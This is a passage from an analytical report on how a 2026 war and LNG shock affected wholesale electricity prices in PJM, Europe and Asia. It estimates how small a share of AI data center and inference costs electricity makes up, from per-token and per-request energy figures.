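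Fuel did contribute to the increase, but almost certainly because of the storm. According to *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026), a press release by the same monitor, the average real-time price of energy was $35.37 per MWh higher in the first quarter than a year before, and fuel and related supplies accounted for $14.92 of that. Over the first half, the price was $20.79 higher, and fuel accounted for $7.26. The first quarter had about 53 percent of the half-year's demand, so its fuel increase alone would have raised the half-year average by almost $7.90. Because that is more than $7.26, fuel must have added slightly less to PJM's price in the second quarter, the first full quarter of the war, than it had a year earlier.

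By the same calculation, the real-time price in the second quarter was about $56, up roughly 9 percent from $51 in 2025. The first-quarter increase was 68 percent.

Oil is the only fuel through which the war might have directly affected PJM's prices. Oil's contribution to the average price in the first half rose by $1.64 per MWh, from $2.44 to $4.08. Some of that increase came from oil-fired plants running during the storm, so the war can account for at most part of it.

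Penalties for exceeding power line limits were the largest single cause of PJM's price increase in the first half, accounting for 45 percent of it. When a line reaches its limit and no plant can relieve it, PJM's operators may let the flow exceed the limit. The market software then adds a penalty to the price, by default $2,000 per MWh, to signal that power is scarce there. On the highest-capacity lines affected, most of the violations came during Winter Storm Fern. Monitoring Analytics considers many of the penalties unjustified. PJM often sets a line's limit about 5 percent below its rating, which triggers the penalty early, and Monitoring Analytics found that PJM applies the penalties incorrectly in about 94 percent of these cases. If that is right, neither fuel costs nor a physical shortage of power caused a good part of the increase.

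### How much data centers contributed

In the first quarter, PJM's total wholesale cost rose 76 percent from a year earlier, to $136.53 per MWh. The monthly total fell from $191 in January to $85 in March while data centers kept running. These figures do not support a claim as strong as the headlines of E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) and Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026), which both attribute the increase to data centers.

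The monitor's own estimate is much smaller. Utility Dive (2026), a trade publication, reported that existing and expected data centers added $10.48 per MWh in the first seven months of the year, or 9 percent of the total cost, all through the capacity market. PJM holds auctions in which plant owners promise to have power available in a future year, and it uses demand forecasts to decide how much to buy. Expected data centers can therefore raise costs for everyone on the grid before they are built.

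Capacity cost $19.34 per MWh in those seven months, up from $8.11 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics attributes most but not all of that increase to data centers. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) attributes to them nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from PJM's last four main auctions. The auctions have also bought less capacity than PJM wanted. Utility Dive put the shortfall at about 210 megawatts in the auction for 2026/2027 and 6,520 megawatts in the next one.

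The forecasts behind these costs are now disputed. In November the monitor and several states' ratepayer advocates, who represent electricity customers, asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

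The 9 percent probably underestimates the total effect, because it leaves out anything data centers add to energy and transmission costs. They must add something to energy costs, since operators need more expensive plants to meet higher demand. Chatham House made the related point that technology companies would still compete with everyone else for fuel and equipment even if they kept their promises to pay for their own power plants. Local power lines also show signs of strain. Monitoring Analytics recorded 6,403 violations on PJM's 230-kilovolt lines in the first half of the year, up from 2,312 a year earlier, including several hours of violations on 26 May in the part of northern Virginia known as Data Center Alley. But PJM's reduced limits triggered about three-quarters of the violations at that voltage, so they are weak evidence of how much data centers overloaded the lines.

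Demand growth is unlikely to explain most of the rise in energy costs. Electricity use in PJM grew by only 1.8 percent in the first seven months, while energy costs per MWh rose 46.5 percent. A small increase in demand can raise costs a lot when the grid is short of power, as it was in January. But that shortage was caused by the weather, and data centers would have made it worse.

The EIA modeled a hypothetical case in which US electricity demand grew 50 percent faster in 2026 and 2027 than it expected. Wholesale prices were 4 to 5 percent higher in most regions but 79 percent higher at the main northern hub in Texas, Utility Dive reported. The EIA concluded that most regions could cope with faster growth but that Texas might struggle to add so many large users so quickly. Texas has since paused new data center connections while it audits the projects.

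Texas prices suggest that data centers do not always make power expensive where they are built. IEEFA, a research institute that supports a faster move to renewable energy, said Texas prices stayed low in July despite record demand, and credited new solar, wind and battery capacity. It blamed PJM's high prices on dependence on gas and oil and slow addition of renewables. IEEFA also said PJM's prices were 70 times those in Texas, but this can only describe short peaks, because PJM's energy cost averaged $87 that month. Its broader point fits the other evidence better, since the EIA expected data center demand to grow fastest in Texas and PJM, and only PJM had a large price increase.

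PJM's costs were also rising steeply before the war. Utility Dive reported that they reached $67 billion in 2025, up 54 percent from 2024, with energy costs up 51 percent. An AI company with data centers in Virginia would have had much the same reason to worry about its electricity costs in spring 2026 even if the Strait of Hormuz had stayed open.

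## Where power did get dearer: Europe and Asia

Premise 2 was largely true in Europe and much of Asia. Gas prices rose sharply in March, and electricity prices followed later and less evenly. By autumn, wholesale power in most of Europe cost about twice as much as a year earlier.

### Why losing a fifth of LNG raised prices so much

The closure of the strait cut off about 20 percent of the world's LNG, and by early April gas in Europe and Asia cost about 70 percent more than before the war, according to Epoch AI. The price rose by much more than supply fell because people cannot quickly use less gas. Households still have to heat their homes, and countries that rely on gas plants still have to run them. American exporters were already at capacity and could not make up the shortfall, so the price had to rise until some buyers stopped buying.

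The poorest buyers gave up first. Pakistan and Bangladesh, which depend on imported LNG, took emergency measures to save fuel and used less electricity as a result, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). (The International Energy Agency, or IEA, is an intergovernmental body, unlike the American EIA.)

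Europe had bought little of its LNG from Qatar, but its gas prices rose too. Cargoes without a committed buyer go to whoever pays most, so Europeans had to bid against Asian companies that had lost their Qatari gas. Asia's share of American LNG exports rose from 16 percent in summer 2025 to 29 percent in summer 2026, according to *No easy heat* (Voloshin, 2026). LNG had replaced much of the European Union's pipeline gas from Russia and made up 45 percent of its gas imports in 2025, so competition for cargoes now affects the whole European gas market.

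Qatar's exports recovered very little. Voloshin counts 18 Qatari cargoes over six months of 2026, compared with 509 a year earlier. Iranian missiles had also disabled two production units at Ras Laffan, and repairing them will take three to five years.

### Gas prices from March to December

The European gas benchmark, TTF, is the price at a Dutch trading point in euros per MWh of energy in the gas. It was roughly €33 before the war, reached €62 after Iran struck Ras Laffan on 19 March, and fell to €44 after the April ceasefire. TTF averaged €54 in July, when the crew of the Al Rekayyat abandoned ship. The energy forecasting company AleaSoft called that the highest monthly average since February 2023.

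The largest increase came in autumn, when TTF rose from €69.81 on 29 September to €103.94 on 30 October, its highest close since December 2022. European companies normally fill underground stores in summer for use in winter, but in 2026 they entered the heating season with too little gas. In early November the stores were 73.8 percent full, the lowest level for the date since records began in 2011, according to *TTF forensics* (Kennedy, 2026).

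The European gas price then fell by nearly a fifth in three trading sessions around the US midterm elections, as traders reacted to talk of ending the war. A forecast of cold weather and outages in Norway helped push it back up to €96 per MWh on 23 November, according to The News International's *European natural gas prices surge 8.6%* (2026). On 4 December European gas cost about $900 per thousand cubic meters, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Биржевые цены на газ в Европе стабилизировались у уровня в $900* (2026). That is a little under €80 per MWh, still more than twice the pre-war price.

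Asian prices followed a similar path. From early March to mid-July, spot LNG in Asia cost on average 65 percent more than before the crisis, according to IEA figures in SteelRadar's *LNG crisis in the Strait of Hormuz increased price differentials* (2026). The price reached $30 per MMBtu by mid-September, when China and India were also using less LNG, as The Express Tribune reported in *High prices choke LNG demand* (2026). In mid-October it was still close to $30, almost ten times the US price. By early December, weak demand in Asia had made Europe the more profitable destination for US LNG cargoes, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *欧洲气价暴跌4.5% LNG流入难解冬季储气风险* (2026).

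### How much dearer gas adds to European power

A European gas plant that turns half of the gas's energy into electricity burns two MWh of gas for each MWh of power, so each €10 rise in the price of a MWh of gas adds €20 to the cost of a MWh of power. The plant's owner must also buy carbon permits, which added about €34 per MWh of power this autumn.

How much of that reaches the wholesale price depends on how often a gas plant is the marginal plant. Futures prices in March indicate what traders expected. SteelRadar reports that European gas had risen by about $30 per MWh, and electricity futures by $60 in Italy, $40 in the United Kingdom and $30 in Germany. In Japan, LNG had risen by $40 and third-quarter electricity futures by $75. Italy thus showed the full two-to-one effect, Japan nearly all of it, and Germany half.

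At first the effect on electricity prices was hard to see. The TTF gas price rose 60 percent from February to March, while the average EU wholesale electricity price fell 9 percent, according to New Energy World's *Solar generation eases European gas price spike despite flexibility challenges* (2026). Oilfield Technology (2026), citing an analysis by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reported that compared with March 2025, power cost 18 percent more in Italy but 16 percent less in France and 22 percent less in Spain.

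Electricity usually gets cheaper in spring, when heating demand falls and solar output rises, so this alone doesn't disprove premise 2. The fair comparison is with the price Europe would have had without the war. The German research institute Fraunhofer ISE concluded in Energy-Charts' *Electricity generation 2026 half year* that from March the war kept German prices from falling as they typically do.

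### Measured electricity prices in spring

This table compares average wholesale power prices in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter of the war, with those in the same quarter of 2025. The European figures come from *Slight increase in generation and consumption* (2026) by SMARD, the German regulator's data service, and the others come from the IEA.

| Market | Change in wholesale electricity price, second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 |
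|---|---|
| Southern Sweden | +67% |
| France | +55% |
| Netherlands | +40% |
| Germany | +37% |
| Japan | more than +30% |
| Poland | +14% |
| India | less than +10% |
| United States | little change |
| Australia | about −45% |

The price changes in the table depended on more than how much gas each country burns. Sweden and France burn very little but had the largest percentage increases, partly because their power had been cheap. French power rose by €19, to €53 per MWh, while German power rose by €25, to €95. In Australia, batteries and renewable power replaced gas plants in the most expensive hours.

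Gas was the main reason for the German increase, according to SMARD, but it was only about 25 percent more expensive than a year earlier. If gas cost €35 per MWh then, it rose by about €9, which would add at most €18 to the price of a MWh of power. Weaker wind and a heatwave help explain the other €7 or more of the increase in power prices. German power averaged €131 per MWh between 18 and 30 June because people ran air conditioners into the evening, after solar output had fallen, and many power plants were closed for maintenance.

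### The autumn increase in Europe

From September, expensive gas affected electricity prices almost everywhere in Europe. The spot price averaged €175 per MWh in October, 70 percent higher than in July, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *European electricity prices surge as winter begins* (2026).

The best estimate of how much of this increase came from gas is in *Warum ist Strom in Europa so teuer?* (Gandhi, 2026), a Fraunhofer ISE analysis of 17 European price zones. Gandhi trained a statistical model on daily data since 2020, including gas and carbon prices, demand, and wind, solar, nuclear and hydroelectric output, then used it to divide each zone's price increase among these causes. As a test, Gandhi trained a version on data up to 2025 and used it to predict German prices in 2026. The average error was €15 per MWh, small enough to identify the main cause but too large to measure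 the effects of minor ones precisely.

German power averaged €178 per MWh from 1 September to 23 November, up from €87 in the same weeks of 2025. That is nearly four times the $52 that the EIA expects US wholesale power to average this year. Gas accounts for €70 to €86 of the €91 increase, depending on the version of the model. Gas had risen by €51, so each extra euro on gas added about €1.40 to €1.70 to power, less than the €2 implied by the two-to-one rule. Each euro added €1.90 when there was little wind and €1.10 when there was a lot.

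In the model, gas added €13 per MWh to the German electricity price in March, €38 in August and €71 in October, compared with the same months of 2025. The commentators who warned in March of higher prices were writing well before most of the increase.

France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants, while Ireland gets more from gas than from any other source. Irish wholesale electricity prices doubled in the 12 months to October, according to The Irish Times' *Wholesale electricity prices doubled in 12 months to October 2026* (2026). Prices had been falling before the war, and in February they were 23 percent lower than a year earlier, the broadcaster RTÉ (2026) reported.

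But the French price more than tripled, from €48 to €167, and nearly caught up with the German one. Lower nuclear output accounts for only €18 of that increase. Gas was the largest cause, as it was in 16 of the 17 zones, including some that burn little of it. Power lines connect these markets, so traders export cheap French power until prices even out or the lines are full. The marginal plant for a French data center can therefore be a gas plant in Germany or Italy. The main exception was Finland, where strong wind and hydroelectric output held the increase to €6.

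In continental Europe, the share of a country's electricity that comes from gas is therefore a poor guide to its power prices. A data center in Paris that bought power at the daily market price had almost the same problem with prices this autumn as one in Frankfurt.

### Asia's separate grids

The gas share is a better guide to power prices in East Asia. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan generate 30 to 40 percent of their power from gas, import nearly all of their gas as LNG, and have no power lines to their neighbors. Japan's power prices rose, as that would suggest, although nuclear plants now supply 10 percent of its power, twice the share in 2022. South Korea and Taiwan are harder to compare because their governments influence what customers pay. State-owned utilities can bear the cost of expensive gas long before it appears in a data center's bill.

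Mainland China generates only about 3 percent of its electricity from gas, so the shock was unlikely to raise its electricity prices much. India was similar because it relies mainly on coal. SteelRadar reports that India's average wholesale price in the first half of 2026 was $48 per MWh, 7 percent lower than a year earlier. Singapore, by contrast, generates nearly all of its electricity from gas.

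### What data center companies and governments did

About a month into the war, Microsoft still promised to spend $5.5 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure in Singapore and another $1 billion in Thailand, as Ang (2026) reported in *Asia’s AI playbook gets a reality check*. The spending is spread over several years, so it shows that Microsoft did not expect a lasting crisis, but it doesn't show that Microsoft found power affordable in April. The announcement also came long before the autumn peak.

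The war may even have sent some business to places with expensive power. Iran had attacked data centers in the Gulf. Sandeep Sethi, who oversees the real estate company JLL's Asia-Pacific data center business, told Ang that AI companies were starting to look at Southeast Asia and India instead.

Indian wholesale prices in the first half of the year do not support Palit's forecast that power would become more expensive for data centers there. But Palit's concern about coal was justified, since the IEA reports that several Asian and European countries switched from gas to coal. German generation from hard coal rose 23.5 percent in the second quarter. The switch reduces demand for gas, which helps limit the price increase, but it also raises emissions. Some operators can avoid the problem, as Google plans to do by using wind and solar power for a very large data center in the Indian state of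 Andhra Pradesh.

Governments have mostly tried to save fuel in general. The European Union's leaders called for voluntary savings. Epoch AI thought that in a severe shortage, Taiwan and South Korea might ration power to businesses to protect households. It expected chip factories to lose power last, which would put data centers at greater risk.

### How much AI computing is affected

A reasonable guess is that a fifth of the world's AI computing is in the regions where the war made power more expensive, but the true share could easily be half that. No precise count by region exists. Epoch AI says that AI data centers are disproportionately in the United States, that Europe and Asia have a significant share, and that the Gulf was probably never going to host more than about 10 percent. If the United States has 60 to 75 percent of the world's AI computing and mainland China has 10 to 15 percent,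 then 10 to 30 percent is left for everywhere else, most of it in Europe and the rest of Asia.

General data center statistics do not isolate the electricity used for AI, because most data centers also run websites, storage and ordinary business software. Ireland's data centers, for example, used 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, or 23 percent of the country's metered electricity, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year* (2026). That is an average of about 0.9 gigawatts, less than the planned capacity of a single AI campus under construction for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates, which is to have more than 1 gigawatt.

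If electricity prices doubled for a fifth of the world's AI computing and stayed the same for the rest, the industry's total electricity bill would rise by 20 percent, assuming everyone started from the same price. The companies using that fifth would see a much larger increase, unless they had fixed their prices in advance.

### Why running sites keep running and planned ones may not

Epoch AI argued in April that electricity prices would have to rise enormously to shut a finished data center, because switching off the chips saves only the running costs. It cites an estimate that electricity for one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, costs about $1,000 a year at US prices, while renting the chip out brings in more than $15,000. If the electricity bill doubled, the owner would still have about $13,000 left before other costs. The bill would have to rise about fifteenfold before shutting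 down made sense.

Europe's previous gas crisis supports this. In August 2022, Irish wholesale power cost more than three times as much as in February 2026. Yet Irish data centers' electricity use rose every quarter that year, from 1,194 gigawatt-hours in the first to 1,457 in the last, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO, 2026). New sites were opening at the time, so some existing ones may have cut back, but the figures rule out a general shutdown.

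The owner of a planned data center can still avoid paying for the building and chips, so the expected income has to cover all costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip would earn $15,000 a year and cost $13,500 for its share of the equipment, building and staff, plus $1,000 for electricity. The owner would expect a profit of $500. If the electricity cost doubled to $2,000, the owner would expect a loss of $500 and should not build. The same increase would be far too small to justify closing a finished site.

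Palit reached a similar conclusion about Asia for different reasons, arguing that companies short of money would spend it on their existing data centers, and that governments would put heavy industry's energy needs ahead of those of new data centers.

However, the decision to build depends on electricity prices over the site's lifetime, so a brief spike matters little. In Japan, connecting a new data center to the grid can take up to ten years, so a company planning one now has more reason to care about prices in the mid-2030s than in autumn 2026. The damage at Ras Laffan could keep LNG scarce for several years, while new export plants in North America should make it cheaper. A company that expects the new supply to outweigh the damage has little reason to cancel, but one that must borrow at high interest rates may not be able to wait to find out.

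## How much of the cost of inference is electricity

Electricity makes up about 7 percent of the yearly cost of a new American data center, and the chips and the equipment around them make up most of the rest. Premise 3, that electricity is a large part of the cost of inference, is therefore mostly wrong. Doubling power prices would add less than a tenth to the cost of an answer.

### What a GPU-hour costs

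AI labs mostly rent their computing power by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The chip's owner has to recover the purchase price within a few years, before newer chips make the chip uncompetitive. The owner also pays for electricity, staff, the building and the network that links the chips.

Epoch AI estimated these costs for a typical hyperscaler's data center in the United States whose computers can draw 1 gigawatt. Its servers contain Nvidia's GB200 chips, which are a generation newer than the H100. The total is $8.5 billion a year. Including the cost of the capital tied up in the equipment, each dollar spent on servers and networking adds 24 cents to the annual total. Each dollar spent on the building adds only 13 cents, because the building lasts longer.

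For electricity, Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and computers that draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average. It also assumes a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.14. PUE is a data center's total electricity use divided by what its computers use, so cooling and other overheads add 14 percent. The yearly bill is then:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $590 million

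That is 7 percent of $8.5 billion.

The data center's annual cost depends much more on how long the chips stay useful than on the price of power. It is about $13 billion if the servers and networking last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven. Electricity makes up 4.5 percent of the cost in the first case and 8.4 percent in the second. Doubling the price of power would add $0.6 billion a year, a tenth of the difference between the two totals.

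That difference also gives a rough idea of what the servers and networking cost, since nothing else changes between the two cases. They probably account for more than 70 percent of the $8.5 billion, which leaves less than a quarter for the building, staff, maintenance, taxes, land and water.

Each GPU in these servers accounts for about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the rack. On that basis, a GPU-hour costs the owner about $1.75, including 12 cents for electricity.

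The older H100 gives a similar result. By the figures Epoch AI cited in April, it uses $1,000 of electricity a year, or 6 to 7 percent of its rent of roughly $2 an hour. This percentage is a share of the price rather than the cost, so it falls when rents rise, even if power costs the same.

### What more expensive power adds

If power prices rose 70 percent, as gas prices did in Europe and Asia early in the war, an H100 would cost another $700 a year to run, or 4 to 5 percent of its annual rental value.

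For the 1-gigawatt data center, each extra cent per kWh adds about $71 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the total cost. The EIA forecasts that US wholesale power prices will rise by about $5 per MWh in 2026, or half a cent per kWh, which would add 0.4 percent to the total cost. The war caused little or none of that price increase.

The increase was much larger in Germany, where expensive gas added €70 to €86 per MWh (8 to 10 cents per kWh at $1.15 to the euro) to the wholesale electricity price between September and November. If the same data center were in Germany and bought all its power at the daily market price, its costs would have been about 7 to 8 percent higher. That is enough to hurt a company with thin profits, but it is small compared with how much the cost of chips could vary, since their useful life is uncertain by several years.

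In April, Epoch AI thought that an energy crisis could stop some planned projects by adding 10 to 20 percent to their total cost. By its cost estimate, power would have to cost 12 to 24 cents more per kWh to add that much. Even in Germany, the average price did not rise that much this autumn, and stopping a new data center would take a forecast of high prices for many years rather than one season.

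### Costs the owner can still avoid

The 7 percent is consistent with the figures the Financial Times and TechUK gave in spring, in which energy was half or more of a data center's operating costs. If the data center in Epoch AI's estimate had operating costs of $1.2 billion a year, its $590 million electricity bill would be about half of that. The other $7.3 billion of its yearly cost would be for things the owner had already bought.

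Electricity's share of total cost is the right figure for deciding whether to build a data center, or for estimating how much AI prices would have to rise if power stayed expensive, because over the long run customers have to pay for the chips as well as the power.

Once the owner has bought the chips, electricity is the largest cost they can still avoid. Its share of the avoidable costs helps the owner decide whether to keep the chips running. The H100's rent and electricity bill show that running them is nearly always worthwhile.

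The larger share also explains why people who run data centers worried more about the war than these figures seem to justify. Some companies own only the building and supply power and cooling for their customers' chips. If electricity is half of such a company's budget, a 70 percent increase in its price raises the budget by 35 percent. The dollar increase is the same as before, but the percentage is larger because the company's budget doesn't include the chips.

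Turning away requests saves even less than switching off chips. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a server with two of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs while it ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. With one request arriving per second, the server drew 1,185 watts and generated 401 tokens per second. With 16 requests per second, it drew 16 percent more power (1,375 watts) and generated almost four times as much text (1,494 tokens per second).

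The extra tokens therefore used about 0.17 joules each, compared with an average of 0.92 joules per token on the busy server. To save electricity when prices are high, a company has to move requests onto fewer servers and switch off the rest.

### Electricity per million tokens

AI labs charge software developers by the token, both for the text a model reads and for the text it writes. The electricity cost of a million tokens is:

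server power (kW) × PUE × electricity price ($ per kWh) ÷ millions of tokens per hour

Spheron, a company that rents out AI chips, says that a server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts during inference. As an illustration with round numbers, if a data center has a PUE of 1.2 and pays $0.08 per kWh, it uses 12 kWh an hour to run that server, which costs $0.96. If the server processes 36 million tokens an hour, the electricity costs a little under $0.03 per million tokens. Renting the eight H100s at $2 an hour each would cost $16 an hour, or about $0.44 per million tokens.

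The number of tokens a server processes per hour varies enormously. A server running a larger model processes fewer, and better software can increase the number on the same chips. But a server that works twice as fast halves both the rent and the electricity cost per token, so electricity's share stays about the same. Rapid improvements in efficiency have made inference much cheaper but have not much changed how sensitive its cost is to the price of power.

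The measurements by Luo and colleagues show that the electricity cost of inference depends heavily on how busy the server is. The table applies the illustration's PUE and electricity price to their results.

| Work done by the same server | Energy per token written (joules) | Electricity cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, 16 requests per second | 0.92 | $0.02 |
| Chat, 1 request per second | 2.96 | $0.08 |
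| Math problems, one at a time | 29.8 | $0.79 |
| Coding agent working alone | 58.4 | $1.56 |

When a server handles many requests together, its chips fetch the model's numbers from memory once for all of them, but with a lone user they do all that fetching for one request. The coding agent, a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, was also less efficient because it had to reread a growing record of its work and because the GPUs sat idle while it ran commands and tests. Large commercial services have enough traffic to stay much closer to the first row, but a company that runs its own model for a few employees may not.

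Prices for using AI models are far above these electricity costs. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates an average price of around $1 per million tokens for work by agents. Its author first assumed about $5 but lowered the figure after seeing data on real use. The illustration's electricity cost of $0.03 is 3 percent of the $1 price.

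Electricity's share is smaller when estimated from one customer's use. Hunner (2026) reports an estimate that Simon Couch, a heavy user of the coding agent Claude Code, uses about 1,300 watt-hours (Wh) a day. At $0.08 per kWh, that is about 10 cents of electricity. The same use would cost $15 to $20 a day at Anthropic's prices for developers, according to Willison (2026), so electricity is between 0.5 and 0.7 percent of the price.

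Company accounts suggest a higher limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion. If electricity is 7 percent of that expense, it is a little under 4 percent of revenue.

By the estimates above, customers currently pay at least 25 times what the electricity costs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted that the cost of intelligence will "eventually converge to near the cost of electricity", according to Beebom's *Sam Altman Reveals ChatGPT’s Energy Bill and the Road to Superintelligence*. If he is right, Premise 3 will become true, and an energy shock would then matter a great deal to AI companies. Chips would first have to become far cheaper relative to the power they use.

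### Energy per request

Measurements of energy use per request offer a separate check because they do not depend on chip prices. The best one for ordinary chat comes from Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, August 2025), which found that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025.

The researchers measured the energy that Google's AI servers used in normal service, added the data centers' overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts. The AI chips used 58 percent of the energy, and the servers' other processors and memory used 25 percent. Idle machines that Google keeps ready for sudden demand used 10 percent, and cooling and other overhead used 8 percent. Counting only the chips in the most efficient data centers would have given a result of 0.10 Wh per prompt.

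The median figure is sensible for describing typical use but less useful for estimating costs, because an electricity bill depends on the average energy per prompt, which is probably higher. Elsworth and colleagues calculated an average for each Gemini model and reported the one for the model that served the median prompt, because a small number of prompts use so much energy that they distort the overall average.

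Altman gave a similar figure in a June 2025 blog post that Willison (2025) quotes. He wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses "about 0.34 watt-hours", but did not explain the method or say whether the figure included cooling and idle machines. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, modeled large-scale inference and found a similar median of 0.31 Wh, with half of all queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. At $0.08 per kWh, 0.34 Wh costs less than 0.003 cents.

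Figures from 2025 may now be too high or too low. Google cut the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly by improving its models. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but that video, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text.

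*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates and adjusts them, where possible, to count the same equipment. The typical values below are medians of the estimates Bahi considered most relevant to each task. The last column assumes electricity costs $0.08 per kWh, as in the illustration.

| Task | Typical energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Electricity cost of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | $0.03 |
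| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | $0.10 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | $0.23 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | $0.38 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | $10 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | $12 |
| One session with a coding agent | 321 | 41–1,200 | $26 |

The chat figure is fairly reliable because five independent estimates for ordinary commercial chatbots fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The other figures are much less certain. Nine of the ten estimates behind the figure for reasoning models come from a single modeling study. Researchers measured the video figures on open models, and no company has published measurements for its commercial video or agent products.

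Some high estimates of the energy used for reasoning may reflect an underused server as much as a demanding task. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 Wh for a long prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5 with reasoning set to high. On the server that Luo and colleagues measured, each hard math problem used 87 Wh when the server handled one at a time. The model wrote about 10,500 tokens per problem, which would have used only 2.7 Wh at the same server's energy per token when busy.

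With reasoning turned on, the model used almost exactly the same energy per token but wrote 75 percent more tokens on the harder set of problems and 21 percent more on an easier one.

Estimates for agents start from records of how many tokens someone used. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, derived the energy per token from published figures for a typical chat query, then multiplied it by the number of tokens in real Claude Code sessions. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather later applied that method and two others to eight weeks of personal use in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 requests to the model and used 3.2 billion tokens. The best estimate of the electricity used was 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt.

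The agent had already processed about 96 percent of those tokens and was rereading them. Rereading takes less energy because the system stores the results of its earlier calculations, but no company publishes how much less. Hausfather assumed that a reread token uses a tenth of the energy of a new one, because AI companies charge about a tenth as much for it. Varying that fraction from 1 to 25 percent produced much of the uncertainty.

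Agents use hundreds of times more electricity than chat, but they also use more chip time, and customers pay more for them. Hausfather's 170 kWh would cost about $14 at the illustration's price, while 3.2 billion tokens at $1 per million would cost $3,200. Electricity would be 0.4 percent of the price, a similar share to Couch's. A company that sells agents instead of chat will have a much larger electricity bill, but a rise in power prices won't necessarily increase its total costs by a larger percentage.

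Energy per chat answer is also a poor basis for estimating an AI company's total electricity use. ChatGPT handled a billion messages a day in December 2024. Bahi calculates that answering them at 0.34 Wh each would take a steady 14 megawatts. OpenAI had about 600 megawatts of computing capacity at the end of that year. Either the average answer used much more than 0.34 Wh or most of the capacity was used for something else, and probably both.

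### Training and inference

Some of OpenAI's computing went to developing new models, which Olson's column treated as a much heavier energy load than inference. Training one model uses far more energy than answering one question, but a lab's costs depend on the totals, and inference now accounts for about as much computing as model development, or more.

OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, a larger share went to research and development, so Olson's claim would have described OpenAI better two years earlier.

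Research and development also includes much more than the long training runs Olson described. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments and to models the companies never release. If that share held at OpenAI in 2025, final training runs used less than an eighth of its computing, and inference used at least four times as much as those runs.

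Epoch AI estimates from reports in The Information that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so inference was 40 percent of the total.

Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that inference makes up about two-thirds of all AI computing, up from one-third in 2023. It adds that CoreWeave, a large neocloud, now uses more than half of its chips for inference. AlgeriaTech gives the same two-thirds share as a projection for 2026 and attributes it to the consulting firm Deloitte, so both estimates may come from the same forecast.

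These are shares of computing or spending, and electricity use may be split differently. Epoch AI points out that research leaves chips idle more often than a final training run does, because experiments fail and researchers wait between them. Idle chips draw less power, so research may use less electricity than its share of spending suggests. But inference services also keep idle machines in reserve, so the size of any difference is unclear.

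Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is about twice the usual estimates for inference alone, so it is roughly consistent with an even split between development and inference.

Olson was right that a lab can postpone training but can't stop answering paying customers. About half or more of the computing now goes to inference, though, so a lab can postpone less of its work than Olson implied. Postponing it would also save little money. Idle chips use less electricity, but the lab or its landlord still has to pay for the chips, which cost more than ten times as much as the power.

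## Who pays when power prices move: contracts and data center owners

Owners of large data centers usually fix the price of some of their electricity in advance, and many charge their customers for the rest. A power company, a bank, a landlord, a cloud provider or an AI lab can therefore end up paying for a rise in wholesale power prices. Premise 4, that the company selling the AI service bears the increase, holds only where its suppliers can pass it on. In April 2026 two of the largest data center landlords told investors that the war would barely affect their profits. One had fixed its power prices, and the other could pass most of its power costs on to its customers.

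### Calculating exposure

A company's exposure is how much its costs rise when energy prices rise, after fixed-price contracts and pass-through. Pass-through is a contract term or pricing decision that moves a cost increase on to the customer. As a formula:

cost increase = electricity's share of cost × share of power bought at floating prices × share of the increase not passed on × rise in the price of power

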